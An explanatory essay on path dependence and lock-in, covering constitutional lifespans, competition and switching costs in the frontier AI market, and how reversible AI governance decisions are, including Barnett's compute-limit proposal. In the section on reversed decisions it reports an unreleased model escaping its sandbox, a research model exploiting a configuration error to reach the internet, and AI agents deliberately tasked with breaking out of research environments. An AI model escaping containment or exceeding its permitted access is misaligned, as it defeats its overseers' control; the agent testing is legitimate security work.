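Constitutions appear to become only somewhat more secure with age. If a constant yearly risk removed half of them by age 18, about 15 per cent would reach 50, not much below the 19 per cent that Elkins and colleagues estimated. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (I-CONnect, 2009) gives figures from their 2009 book, in which the risk of replacement peaks at about 27 per 1,000 at age 15 and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. (Those rates look too low, because even a constant 27 per 1,000 would leave nearly 60 per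 cent of constitutions in force at 19.) Some of the decline could arise because countries with frequent coups lose their constitutions early, leaving the more stable countries in the sample. The decline is therefore only limited evidence that age itself protects a constitution.

More recent data show how much the base rate depends on which countries a researcher chooses. In November 2025 the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counted constitutions by region, including those still in force.

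| Region | Average duration of all constitutions | Average age of those in force |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, US and Canada | 43 years | 105 years |
| Oceania | 52 years | 67 years |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 15 years | 42 years |

Jones dates the British constitution to 1689. Without that constitution, the average age in the first row would be about 95. None of the 25 countries in that row has adopted a new constitution this century. In Latin America and the Caribbean, constitutions written before 1945 lasted about 18 years on average, while later ones have already lasted about 31 years.

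This seems to contradict the 2007 study, which found that the average lifespan fell from 21 years to 12 after the end of the First World War. But Jones left out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, where many new states have written constitutions since 1945, so his figures are a better guide to the regions he covered than to the world as a whole. He also reported observed durations, while Elkins and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for constitutions still in force.

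Constitutional amendments are much more common than replacements. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* (2026), which extended the data through 2025, added 74 amendments and only four new constitutions, in Tunisia, Gabon, Togo and Guinea. Most amendments change little. When Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 characteristics, a constitution after a year of amendments correlated at 0.98 with the earlier version. A replacement correlated at 0.53 with its predecessor, so even countries that adopt a new constitution keep a good deal of the old one.

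A constitution can also outlast the regime that wrote it. Augusto Pinochet's government introduced Chile's constitution in 1980, seven years after his coup. It remained in force, with significant amendments, after the return to democracy, and voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. Colombia likewise went through several regime changes under a single constitution. The Dominican Republic, by contrast, adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and the 2007 study while its government remained authoritarian.

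Elkins and colleagues found that wars and political crises endanger constitutions, although more than half survive even major shocks. Flexibility appears to help constitutions last. They estimated that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Countries that choose flexible rules may differ in other ways that the study did not measure, so the effect could be smaller. But the result fits the idea that layering and conversion can help an institution survive. If so, drafters who want their constitution to last have a reason to make it easy to amend, although that also makes its individual provisions less secure.

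## Whether the market for frontier AI locks in

Whether the market for frontier AI locks in depends mainly on two of the five conditions listed earlier, reinforcement and costly reversal. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Nobody designed this market to stay as it is, whereas people who write constitutions usually want them to last.

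One level of a market can lock in while another does not. Typewriter makers, for example, competed hard in the 1890s even as they adopted the same keyboard one after another. For frontier AI, four things could lock in: the leading firm, the small group of firms able to build such models, the technical approach they share, and the chips, software and protocols they all rely on.

### How long a leader stays ahead

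Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of lead up to June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The 17 models that took the lead held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

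The lead often passed between models from the same firm, though, and OpenAI's new models mostly overtook its own earlier ones. OpenAI held five of the six longest leads. On Epoch's scores, an OpenAI model was ahead from August 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days in November and December when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

Some of the changes in the lead were also tiny. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch's own table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and the uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide. Epoch notes that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

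These figures are good evidence that no single model entrenches itself, but weaker evidence that no firm does. They also measure capability, whereas the lead in Arthur's model is a lead in adoption. Sales are a closer measure of adoption. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI within months.

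| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's sales | Anthropic's sales | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 45% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 63% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | 63% |

The OpenAI figures are press estimates from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Anthropic's come from the filings for its November IPO, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (the first-quarter figure is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters). The comparison overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's because, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, Anthropic records the full value of certain sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales.

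Even so, a threefold lead did not protect OpenAI, and Anthropic's new lead did not grow by itself in the third quarter. For a market to tip, the leader must win a larger share of new business than it already holds, and Anthropic's share stayed flat. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled that quarter, helped by discounts intended to undercut Anthropic. One flat quarter is limited evidence, though, and Anthropic's growth seems to have picked up again. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in November the company gave its run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) as $81 billion, compared with about $68 billion for third-quarter sales multiplied by four.

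The two firms also lead in different parts of the market. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, while Anthropic's prospectus barely mentions consumers. Two suppliers can both survive if their customers want different things, as was the case with ring and mule spinning machines.

### Why some customers switch and others stay

An adopter in Arthur's model chooses one technology and keeps it, but AI customers can use several at once, which economists call multi-homing. Most business customers pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, and can send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one.

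Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied this with daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. The data covered January to April 2025, a period with three major model releases. Developers took up each new model quickly, and usage settled within a few weeks. All four popular apps he examined used a mix of models. In two coding apps, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second.

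Fradkin also found some customer loyalty. When Claude 3.7 arrived, use of Claude 3.5 fell, but use of rival models did not visibly change. Demand for Claude 3.7 stayed high although it cost $3 per million tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one version of it scored 60.4 per cent on a coding test, compared with 72.9 for Gemini. Fradkin could not tell whether customers were paying for quality the test did not measure, for the brand, or for a model that worked better with their tools. Only the last explanation involves a switching cost. Customers paying for quality would leave once a rival offered more of it.

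OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its users probably switch more readily than most. But other evidence from 2026 suggests that business customers can move quickly too. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports, citing data from the corporate card company Ramp, that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests between models, open models (which anyone can download and run) processed 13 per cent of the text in April and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers evidently moved a great deal of routine work to open models in four months but kept paying for the top models where they thought it mattered.

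Contracts do little to keep customers from leaving. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals they can't cancel. At the end of June, its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than it sold in the second quarter.

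Investment analysts disagree about whether switching costs hold customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months but switching costs do not. By PitchBook's figures, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had 54 per cent of the corporate market for AI coding. Companies had built it into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software, so replacing the model would not be enough to replace the product. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, was more cautious, listing integration this deep among the hurdles that Anthropic still had to clear.

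More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, which is consistent with either fickle or loyal customers. Anthropic may have to win its customers again with each release, which would make its business precarious. But loyal customers who upgrade whenever a new Claude appears would produce the same figure, and Fradkin's data show people doing that. A better test would be how many customers leave when a rival is clearly ahead for a year, but since GPT-4 no model has been ahead for long enough to run it.

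So switching away from the leading firm is at most moderately costly. The cost is probably highest for companies that have rebuilt their software development around one product, and low for those that buy text by the token.

### Who can afford to compete

A new competitor needs compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run the models. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to a Financial Express report on the revised prospectus. That is about thirteen years of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate.

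Entering the market also takes a lot of money. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held about $132 billion of it, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or up to about $64 billion, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic had also arranged to raise $26 billion from companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Axios reported in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion, which it said could make Anthropic's lead short-lived.

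Reinforcement is easier to see in the market than in a single firm. Sales pay for compute, compute produces better models, and better models bring more sales. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, about 60 per cent of its revenue. To match this, a newcomer without sales would have to raise that much from investors every six months.

Some of the established firms have a further advantage because they own the computing capacity that others rent. Anthropic told investors that it competes for compute with companies that have much more money, run their own data centres and often design their own chips. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers, resellers and rivals. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access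 to computing capacity.

High entry costs do not guarantee that the group's current members will stay in it. Anthropic owes much of the money it has committed even if its customers use very little, and those customers can leave. If demand fell, a heavily committed firm could fail quickly, and another company could take over its data centres. The group might then stay small while its membership changed.

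Money alone does not guarantee the lead either. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, released Grok 4 in July 2025 after a training run that Epoch speculatively estimates used more than seven times as much computation as GPT-5's. Grok 4 scored 147 on the capabilities index, and GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. But xAI had come close within about two years, which suggests that a new company with billions of dollars could still join the leading developers.

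Following the leaders is much cheaper. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, a gap of 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch study, from October 2025, put the lag at three months. The Chinese open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier, with roughly a seventh of the training computation by Epoch's estimates. Those estimates leave out the experiments before each training run, so they understate the computation both firms used.

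Many customers are satisfied with models a few months behind the frontier, which keeps prices falling. Morningstar calculated that the cost of processing a given amount of text at a given level of quality fell by 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and late 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. Falling prices make it hard for a leading firm to build up the profits that would finance a permanent advantage. The barrier to joining the leading group is real, but it limits competition in developing frontier models much more than competition in selling AI.

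### Whether the winning design was lucky

Almost all of these firms build on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. To predict the next piece of text, a transformer compares the current position with all earlier ones, an operation called attention. Chips can do these comparisons in parallel, which makes training fast. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

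In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called one way such a design could win the "hardware lottery". An idea wins the lottery if it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example was neural networks, which include transformers. Researchers had the essential algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time handled them badly. Graphics chips, which companies later developed for video games, turned out to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks require. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

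Graphics chips tilted the result from outside the model, as the dog does on Arthur's island. Researchers chose neural networks because they ran well on these chips, and chip makers then reinforced that choice by adapting their designs to neural networks, and later to transformers. An approach that needs different arithmetic now starts further behind than it would have in 2012.

Research also has switching costs. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that scientists train for years in existing methods, that reviewers trained in those methods judge new ones, and that funders prefer proposals with preliminary results, which established approaches can supply more easily. His cases come from physics, biology and statistics, not AI. He also claims that better frameworks almost certainly exist, but this is as hard to confirm as the claim about electric cars that Liebowitz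 and Margolis rejected.

Some evidence suggests that the transformer can change from the inside. State-space models, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known, keep a running summary of the text, so their computation grows only in proportion to its length. By the end of 2025, IBM and Nvidia had both released language models that replaced most of the attention layers with Mamba layers and kept a few for comparisons that are hard to make from a summary. Alibaba made a similar change in its Qwen3-Next model. These changes resemble layering in a political institution.

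By contrast, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a form of attention that needs less computation in its M1 model of June 2025 but returned to the ordinary form for M2 a few months later. Its engineers explained that the software for the alternatives was less mature and that the alternatives' weaknesses were hard to detect in tests. The first reason is an example of the hardware lottery, since nothing about the mathematics of the more efficient method required its tools to be worse.

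OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish little about the designs of their best models, so it is unclear how far they have moved from the transformer. The transformer may be like petrol cars in Page's account, which would win nearly every time if history were rerun, or its success may owe a good deal to the chips. Either way, switching designs is cheaper than changing railway gauge was, because a firm trains a new model every few months and can change the design each time, and customers who buy text by the token would hardly notice.

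### Chips, software and shared protocols

Nvidia's position in this market most resembles QWERTY's. In 2007 it released CUDA, a system for programming its graphics chips. Engineers learned it, wrote libraries in it and built the common tools of machine learning on top of it, which gave each new user more reason to choose Nvidia's chips. Programmers who switch have to learn a new system, as typists who left QWERTY had to learn a new layout. A competing chip with a higher rated speed can still lose because the software runs badly on it.

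The largest buyers, however, can pay to escape lock-in to Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both kinds as well as Nvidia's. By thezvi's figures, Anthropic has contracted to spend $111 billion with Google's cloud business, $110 billion with Amazon's, and up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from two smaller companies. Like an employer with a large typing pool, firms of this size can switch without waiting for anyone else, and the saving seems to be worth the trouble. Rewriting software for another chip would take a much bigger share of a university laboratory's or small company's budget, so lock-in is probably stronger among small users than large ones.

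All these chips depend on the same manufacturing base. Most of the world's most advanced capacity is in Taiwan, chiefly at TSMC. Anthropic told investors that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are at an early stage and may not reduce the dependence much in the foreseeable future. No other level of the industry is both so self-reinforcing and so hard to reverse. Chip makers learn by producing, a new factory takes years to build, and customers can't switch manufacturers just by rewriting code.

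Protocols for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software) have followed a more familiar course. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to a company's files, calendars and databases. As more tools supported the protocol, it became more useful to developers of AI models, and their adoption gave toolmakers more reason to support it. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google soon afterwards. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and others under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

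That is a network effect, and the protocol may prove as hard to replace as a railway gauge. But a locked-in protocol makes the choice of model more open, because a company that has connected its databases through it can connect a different model without starting again. PitchBook's argument about switching costs would be stronger if each model maker had kept its own format.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) suggests a source of dependence that a protocol would not remove. As AI systems write more of the world's software, control over the means of producing it becomes strategically important, and a country or firm that loses the ability to develop and check its own software may struggle to regain it. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it identifies a barrier to switching that grows with use, since people lose skills they no longer practise.

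### AI that helps to build AI

The strongest candidate for increasing returns is the use of AI in AI research. A firm with a better model could use it to write code, run experiments and design the next model sooner, and so widen its lead. The evidence for increasing returns at the level of the firm is otherwise weak. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, "closing the loop" in this way is the core of the company's business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

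Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is already delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. It also says that the company does not yet have a system that could design and develop its own successor, and that getting there is not inevitable. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

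If AI did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the remaining 74 per cent took as long as before, a project would finish in 74 per cent of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Supervised work is not instant, so the true gain from those tasks is smaller, although AI may also help with tasks it does not lead. Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration, as this arithmetic would suggest.

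AI can also speed up AI research without the speed-up sustaining itself. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in research speed leads to a better model that adds another 8 per cent, which leads to one that adds 6.4 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero and, ignoring compounding, add up to about 50 per cent. If each gain were instead at least as large as the last, the gains would continue until something else ran short, such as compute. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and others judged that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, which puts AI research in the first case for now. But the share of work that Claude leads rose very quickly over six months, so that judgement could soon be out of date.

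Even a self-sustaining process would lock in a leading firm only if that firm kept the benefit to itself. A leader that starts four months ahead of its rival and works 1.35 times as fast will be just over eight months ahead after a year, and its lead will keep growing. But if the rival gets the same speed-up four months later, by buying or building a similar coding agent, the lead stops growing at about five and a half months. AI companies sell many of their best research tools to the public, so the situation so far has been closer to the one where the rival catches up in speed. A steadily growing lead would become more likely if firms kept their strongest models for their own use.

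If private feedback were already strong, leads would be getting longer. GPT-4 led for a year, and no closed model after it had led for nearly as long by June 2026. Open models' lag did grow from three months to four, but a one-month change between two short periods could easily be noise.

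## Whether current decisions about frontier AI are hard to reverse

A lead in the AI market has so far been easy to lose. Rules about developing AI could last longer, because people often write rules to be hard to change. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) state a common version of this view in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, an analysis of African AI policy, writing that today's institutions and regulations "will shape AI trajectories for decades". They think countries that help write the rules early are more likely to influence the outcome.

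The claim that current decisions about frontier AI are hard to reverse is a forecast, and most of the decisions that could test it are less than two years old. We can still compare each decision with the five conditions by asking who made it, what else they could have done, what now reinforces the result, and what it would take to undo it.

### Decisions already reversed

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

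Anthropic made both decisions itself, and it could have kept the pledge. But a pledge to pause has something like a network effect, because it puts each company at less of a disadvantage as more of its rivals make it. Too few rivals made one, so competition worked against the pledge. Anthropic could restore the pledge in another version of the policy. Someone who checked only whether the company still had a Responsible Scaling Policy would have missed the change.

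The European Union changed course by legislation. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that came into force six days before that date moved the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready, and the European Parliament and the member states could have rejected it.

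This reversal was easier because the high-risk duties had not yet applied to anyone and so, unlike American employer health insurance, had few defenders. Companies that prepared early did lose some of the benefit of doing so. Bringing the duties forward again would take another EU law, and the one that postponed them took about eight months.

OpenAI's decisions to pause and restart frontier training lasted only weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, then stopped again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI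 model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI alone decided when to pause and when to restart. By late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, *AI #196*. A pause is meant to end, so the restart does not show that it failed, and the repairs may outlast the pause. But pausing did not make another pause more likely or the restart harder.

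### Commitments too new to judge

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems
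- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The main alternative was a federal law, which the administration has repeatedly rejected. The one-page accord has no formal means of enforcement. President Trump called it "morally binding". The White House was then considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. By early December it had set dates instead. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January.

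A company could leave the accord with some embarrassment, but leaving might become harder over time for two reasons. First, auditors and internal teams would have an interest in continuing their work, and outsiders could compare their reports from year to year. Second, a public promise may have legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies, and a firm that promised an audit and skipped it might face questions about that too. Neither effect could be visible before the first audits.

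The dialogue between the United States and China also rests on promises. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House said would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

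Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough.

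So far, little reinforces this agreement. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump told Xi that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has only two years left in office. Either government could end the talks by not attending. An incident channel might last longer if officials used it and found it helpful, since each side would then lose something by closing it.

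### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in September. On 30 November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it.

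The essay sets out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before they train models or use them internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. Companies could not further train or release models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

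Anthropic also acted alone, delaying pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is about half the lead. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

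Outsiders cannot check much of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough. The newsletter also found that Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, so this is some evidence that the delay is real. The timing also means that the company chose to delay before it made the delay part of a public campaign.

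A law would be harder to reverse than a company's own schedule, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay Congress had not passed one and there was no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small companies can't absorb the fixed cost of complying as large ones can. OpenAI's leaders instead proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

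### Releases that nobody can recall

Some decisions are immediately irreversible. The clearest example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit internet connection can transfer in a little over two hours. A company can cut off customers who use a model through its servers, but it can't retrieve copies of weights it has published.

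An irreversible release may have little consequence, because most published models lose their importance as better ones appear. The best open models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that withholds an ordinary model usually delays the public's access to that capability by months. Releasing an ordinary model therefore meets the condition that the decision is hard to reverse, but not the condition that the outcome depended on that one decision. The first open model that could, for example, greatly help someone make a biological weapon would be different, because defenders could have used the months of delay to prepare.

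Publishing an algorithm is similarly hard to reverse. Google could not have withdrawn the transformer after publishing it in 2017, and researchers elsewhere might have developed something like it even if Google had not published it. Companies and smaller groups are now publishing methods for distributed training, which spreads the training of one model across many separate groups of chips.

Decisions to export chips are partly reversible. An exporter can revoke permission to rent a chip in a remote data centre, but a chip that has left the country is harder to get back. The American rule of November covers both. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres there. A later administration could withdraw the rule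 in a day, but could not easily recover chips shipped before the rule existed.

### Barnett's closing window

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks which of these developments would prevent governments from imposing strict limits on AI if they later decided that the risks were unacceptable. He does not assume that governments should stop AI now.

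To answer, he assumes limits that prohibit any training run using more than a fixed amount of computation. States would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that undermined the threshold. Each state would let the others verify its compliance. People could keep using existing models.

The plan concentrates on training because it is easier to find. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a dangerous model already exists, governments would also have to watch very small groups of chips. Deleting the model would not remove that need, because ordinary training produces many copies on different machines and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that all of them are gone. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could do little harm itself but could help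 build a more dangerous successor.

He describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new approaches, or gains from running models for longer; building a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive without human help |
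| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips; spread of chip manufacturing; distributed training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Three of the four reversible developments depend mainly on political will, whereas the five hardest to reverse all concern knowledge or models. The order of events therefore matters, as it does in any path-dependent process. An agreement to accept inspections would achieve much more before someone built a dangerous model than it would a year afterwards.

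Algorithmic progress has the most predictable effect. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a small, unmonitored group of chips can do a thousandth of the computation needed to train a dangerous model. At the slower rate, it could train such a model after a little over six years, and at the faster rate after about twenty months.

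Barnett admits nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. He concludes that governments should act early and recommends steps he thinks would cost relatively little, including tracking chips, requiring new chips to report their location, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. He would also keep chip production concentrated in a few places, make companies report dangerous capabilities and incidents, and start exchanging information with China.

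The argument depends on several disputable assumptions, including that the amount of computation used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous it is. If a modest model becomes dangerous when it runs for long enough, counting the chips used in training protects less than it appears to. Barnett acknowledges this possibility and proposes monitoring the running of models too, which is much more intrusive.

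He also assumes that the United States and China could agree and bring their allies along. His precedent is the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles and silos are easier to count than chips and computer files. He concedes that world leaders are unlikely to agree to such inspections today, and nothing in the reports from Shenzhen suggests that Trump and Xi discussed them.

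Because no threshold is visible, the advice to act before it is too late would have been as valid in 2023 as in 2026, and it will still be valid in 2030, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend. The town choosing a heating system could calculate what keeping an option open was worth, but governments can't, because they don't know the values or the probabilities. The case is therefore stronger for cheaper measures, such as reporting and research into chip monitoring, than for expensive ones.

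Keeping the option open could also entrench the power of the firms and states that own chips and chip factories, if small buyers can only rent chips and a few factories make all of them. Barnett counts the influence of AI companies among the threats to restraint, so one of his remedies could increase that threat. He also does not discuss the aging of chips. A government that loses track of today's chips but monitors all new ones would gradually regain control as the old ones became obsolete, unless more efficient algorithms kept them useful.

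### The view that institutions will have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They distinguish improving AI methods, building products with them, getting people to use the products, and reorganising firms and laws around them. The later stages are much slower than the first. Hospitals and courts, for example, adopt new systems cautiously because mistakes can do serious harm.

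Their main historical example is factory electrification, which Paul David studied after the typewriter. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had still done little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no decision made in 2026 is likely to settle much by itself. Most consequences would come from many later choices about how to use AI, and there would be time to correct mistakes, as scholars of gradual institutional change expect. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to cope with whatever goes wrong. They oppose limiting who can have powerful models because they think such limits are hard to enforce and concentrate control in a few companies, whose failures would then do more damage. Barnett, by contrast,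 regards a concentrated industry as useful to governments.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) clarifies that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable, and that millions of people can receive a new feature long before they change how they work. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) is a joint article by proponents of the normal-technology view and researchers who had forecast that AI would very rapidly take over AI research. Both sides agreed that systems matching humans at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if they arrived and spread soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon such systems will come and how much obstacles to adoption will slow their spread.

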